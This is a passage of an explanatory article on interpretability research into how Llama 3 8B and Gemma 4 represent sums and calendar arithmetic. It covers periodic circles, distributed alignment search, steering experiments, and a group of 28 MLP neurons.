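Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to avoid copying more information than they intended. This method looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry a particular piece of information. They allowed at most 16 directions out of 4,096.

Suppose the researchers want to find the directions for the starting month. They take an activation from "six months after October" and copy only its components along the candidate directions into the activation from "two months after April". If those directions carry the starting month and nothing else, the answer should change from June to December, which is two months after October. The method adjusts the directions to make this work as often as possible on training pairs, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure how often it works on new pairs.

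At the last token of the prompt, the best directions around layer 18 gave the expected answer in the following shares of new pairs:

| What the researchers replaced | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, before the layer's MLP | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
| Offset, before the layer's MLP | 97.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.8% |
| Answer, after the layer's MLP | 85.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

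For addition, the "starting value" and "offset" are the first and second numbers. They were harder to replace separately, perhaps because the model had already partly combined them.

After the MLP, the researchers could no longer replace the starting month reliably, and accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points. Layer 18's MLP therefore does much of the computation that combines the month with the offset, and it has the same function in ordinary addition. The order of the layers also fits the earlier circuit analyses of Llama 3 8B, in which attention heads in layers 15 and 16 copy the numbers to the last position.

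If Llama rotated around the circle of months, the answer should appear on that circle as soon as the model has combined the inputs. Probes found the circle at the starting month's position in every layer tested, but found no reliable circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25. The probes covered only the five main directions of variation, so they could have missed a weaker circle at layer 18.

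### Exchanging months and sums

Feucht and colleagues then copied answers between tasks. If Llama represents "six months after August" as 14 at layer 18, the same information should be present after 6+8. Copying it from the sum into any month question should produce February.

The copies at layer 18 produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers ordinary month questions correctly. The researchers had found the directions for each task separately, so they had not selected for any match between months and numbers.

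The reverse experiment gives the clearest evidence against rotation. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should make the model answer 14 (6 + 8), and copies from month questions produced the predicted total in more than 60% of cases. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they led to different numbers. A circle of twelve would have placed them at the same point, so copies from it would have led to the same number. The copies also never made a month more likely as the answer to a sum.

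Llama often had the right total even when it got the month wrong. It fails on "twenty months after October", for example, where the total is 10+20=30 and the correct answer is June. Among the month questions it got wrong, 63% of the copies into a sum still revealed the correct total, so in those cases the addition was right and a later step failed.

Sometimes the model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it doesn't need a hundreds digit when it adds months, because the totals are small. The periods they found in the model (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) also explain why the error is exactly 100. Each divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles.

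The results for weekdays are less consistent. Copying from weekday questions into sums gave numbers that were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. When Feucht and colleagues allowed for this shift, copying from sums into weekday questions worked reasonably well. In their later steering experiments, though, treating Saturday as 0 worked best, which makes Monday 2. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. Unlike months, weekdays have no single conventional numbering, since calendars differ on which day begins the week.

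### Steering with directions learned from sums

The experiments so far show that months and sums share information, but not what form it takes. To find out, Feucht and colleagues used only ordinary sums to train two probes for each period from 1 to 150, which predicted the sine and cosine of the total from the activations. The signals were clear for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. For longer periods, they were strong but spread over neighbouring periods, and the researchers chose 50 and 100, partly because these suit decimal numbers.

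They then used the same directions to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. For example, "four months after March" has a total of 3 + 4 = 7, which gives July. Turning the position on each circle to the angle for 6 should change the answer to June. On average, these changes moved the model's predictions to the intended month, weekday or hour, even though the probes had not been trained on any of these questions.

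To get this result, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Even then, steering mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January", though it worked for most targets on "seven months after January". The model evidently has other information about the total that counteracts the change.

For the calendar and clock questions, all the targets lay within one cycle, so these interventions never required the model to convert a total such as 14 to February. They support the claim that the model represents the sum periodically, but the evidence that it converts totals comes from the copying experiments.

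### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the MLP neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. For each neuron, they measured the share of its output vector's length that lies along the directions they had found for the answer to ordinary sums. For a random vector, this share would be about 0.06. They kept the neurons above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye, which left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer.

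The same search for the other tasks found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the hours neurons were among the 28 for addition. The researchers then tested accuracy without the 28 neurons, and with every other neuron in the layer's MLP switched off:

| | Normal model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
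| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover offsets within one cycle. The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution, but the last experiment left all the other layers intact, so they are far from a complete addition circuit. Accuracy also stays well above chance without these neurons, so other components must be able to supply part of the answer.

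Most of the errors added by using only the 28 neurons came from sums of two large numbers. The threshold may have excluded neurons with long periods, which help establish a number's rough size.

The 28 neurons also mattered for new wordings of the questions, but they were not always enough. When the question asked about a flight leaving in a certain number of hours, the unmodified model got 39% right. Accuracy fell to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons left in the layer, so that wording seems to depend more on other neurons.

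The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the total at its group's period, and its output vector lies mainly along the circle with that period. The groups' output directions are at right angles to one another, so the model can compute the total's position on each circle separately.

Each of Llama's MLP neurons computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. In one neuron with period 5, the first value responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and the second responds to offsets such as six and eleven, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. By the researchers' measure, 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task handle the inputs separately in this way. In the other 11, both values depend on both inputs.

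Neurons that read the inputs separately could directly provide the products of waves that the clock algorithm needs. But in ordinary addition all 28 neurons mix the inputs, and Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the trigonometric formulas predict the neurons' activity, so it is unclear whether layer 18 combines the two numbers with the clock, the pizza or another method.

### Adding 18 and 4 on several circles

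The question "What time is four hours after 18:00?" shows how the groups work together. Adding the angles for 18 and 4 on each circle gives:

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Angle for the total | Numbers at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, … |

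For period 5, the angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 degrees after subtracting a full turn. The right answer, 22, is in every row. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points towards the total. Feucht and colleagues plotted the arrows for this question and found that they pointed in the right direction for all four periods.

A number's position on the period-10 circle determines its position on the circles of periods 2 and 5. But 21 and 22 are only 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, while they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. When the researchers switched off the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which are odd when the answer is even. The short periods therefore help the model separate the right answer from nearby numbers, as they did in the GPT-2 experiments of Zhou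 and colleagues.

The four circles still can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42. Circles with periods of 50 and 100 could, but the neurons with those periods were almost inactive for this question. Llama must get the approximate size of the total elsewhere, perhaps from other neurons or from information that reached the last position before layer 18.

### What the toy networks predicted

The toy results predicted the form of the calculation well. Like the networks for addition modulo 113, Llama represents the total with sines and cosines, uses several circles because one would be ambiguous, and has neurons that mostly work at a single period.

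The prediction failed on the period and the number of steps. A toy network trained on months would be expected to use circles that close after twelve steps and to reach February directly. Llama first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Period 2 fits both methods because it divides both 12 and 10, but periods 5 and 10 fit only decimal addition. On the circle of period 10, 14 is at 144 degrees, while a model that had already reduced the total to 2 would be at 72 degrees.

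The most likely reason is that a toy network learns one task with symbols it sees nowhere else, whereas Llama already has number features with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Llama can reuse these for the calendar if it also learns which number each month stands for. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B similarly tended to reuse the addition it had already learned when they gave it sums in base 8.

A toy transformer trained on ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours together might also use one adder for all of them, so reuse may not depend on pretraining with general text. The toy networks that motivated the prediction were each trained on only one task, so they had no method from another task to reuse.

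### One algorithm or many heuristics

Considered separately, many of the 28 neurons would count as heuristic neurons. One is active for even totals, which matches the modulo type described by Nikankin and colleagues. But the groups' outputs add up to the total's position on each circle, and the same neurons do this for numbers and for months, so it is hard to describe this part of the model as only a bag of heuristics.

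The steering experiment also suggests that later neurons in Llama use a shared representation of the sum. Earlier evidence for this was stronger in GPT-J than in Llama. When Feucht and colleagues changed only the representation of the sum, the answers usually changed to match. However, they needed to make a large change, so some neurons may also rely on other information.

Later layers could still contain many heuristics. The search covered one layer and selected neurons that write the total, so it would have missed neurons near the output that raise the scores of particular answers. Layer 18 might calculate the total systematically, and range or pattern neurons could then help turn it into a token.

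The conversion from a total to a month looks less systematic than the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how it works, but accuracy falls with the number of cycles in the total:

| Total | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| In the third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

A reliable procedure for taking remainders would work equally well in every row. The errors are also regular, and for a given total they are often off by the same amount. The model might have memorised what small totals mean, or it might subtract 12 unreliably.

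Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe language models as combinations of parallel mechanisms that differ in reliability. They warn that a model can answer wrongly even when one of its mechanisms follows a sound procedure, because other signals outweigh it. When Llama answers a question about months wrongly, it has often done the addition correctly, though the failure seems to come from an unreliable step after the addition as much as from competition between mechanisms.

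### A different picture in Gemma 4

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama, and only questions that move forward in time. Other models may calculate differently, and so may Llama on questions that move backward, such as which month is four months before July.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked for a common representation of numbers in Gemma4-12B-it, a model that reads both text and images. They gave it additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, as text or as pictures of the same expressions. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions at layer 43 of 48 that control the answer.

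Within text or within images, directions found for one operation had 77% as much effect on the other as the directions found for that other operation itself. This supports the idea that a pretrained model uses much of the same number representation for different tasks, and extends it to subtraction.

Directions for the same operation retained only 53% between text and images. When the researchers rotated and rescaled them with a fitted formula, the directions retained 91% on new problems, while a random rotation failed. Numbers from text and from images therefore have similar arrangements but lie in different directions. This is a weaker form of sharing than in Llama, where the same neurons add both numbers and months.

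Gemma writes a two-digit answer one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues found that it represents the second digit before it writes the first. They separated the 22 directions into 9 that determine the digit the model is about to write and 13 that have little immediate effect. They then combined the 9 from one problem with the 13 from another, for example from problems whose answers were 52 and 57. The model still wrote 5, and in 78% of such cases the second digit of the other problem's answer became its top prediction for the next token. A model with digit tokens can therefore hold a complete two-digit result before it writes anything, although these short sums don't test whether it can resolve a long chain of carries.

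The results conflict most clearly over the circles. In Llama-3.1-8B, Juan and colleagues found that the 11 directions most closely aligned with periodic features recovered about 84% of the effect of all the directions that control the answer. Steering along periodic features made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of cases. These separate experiments support the account of Feucht and colleagues. In Gemma, the corresponding 11 directions recovered only 23%, and steering worked in about 5% of cases, close to chance.

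Gemma's activations contain visible circles for the last digit, but they account for little of what controls its answers. Juan and colleagues attribute this to a more distributed representation in modern multimodal models. Tokenization could also explain it, since Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time while Llama writes each of these answers as one token. The two models also differ in size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.
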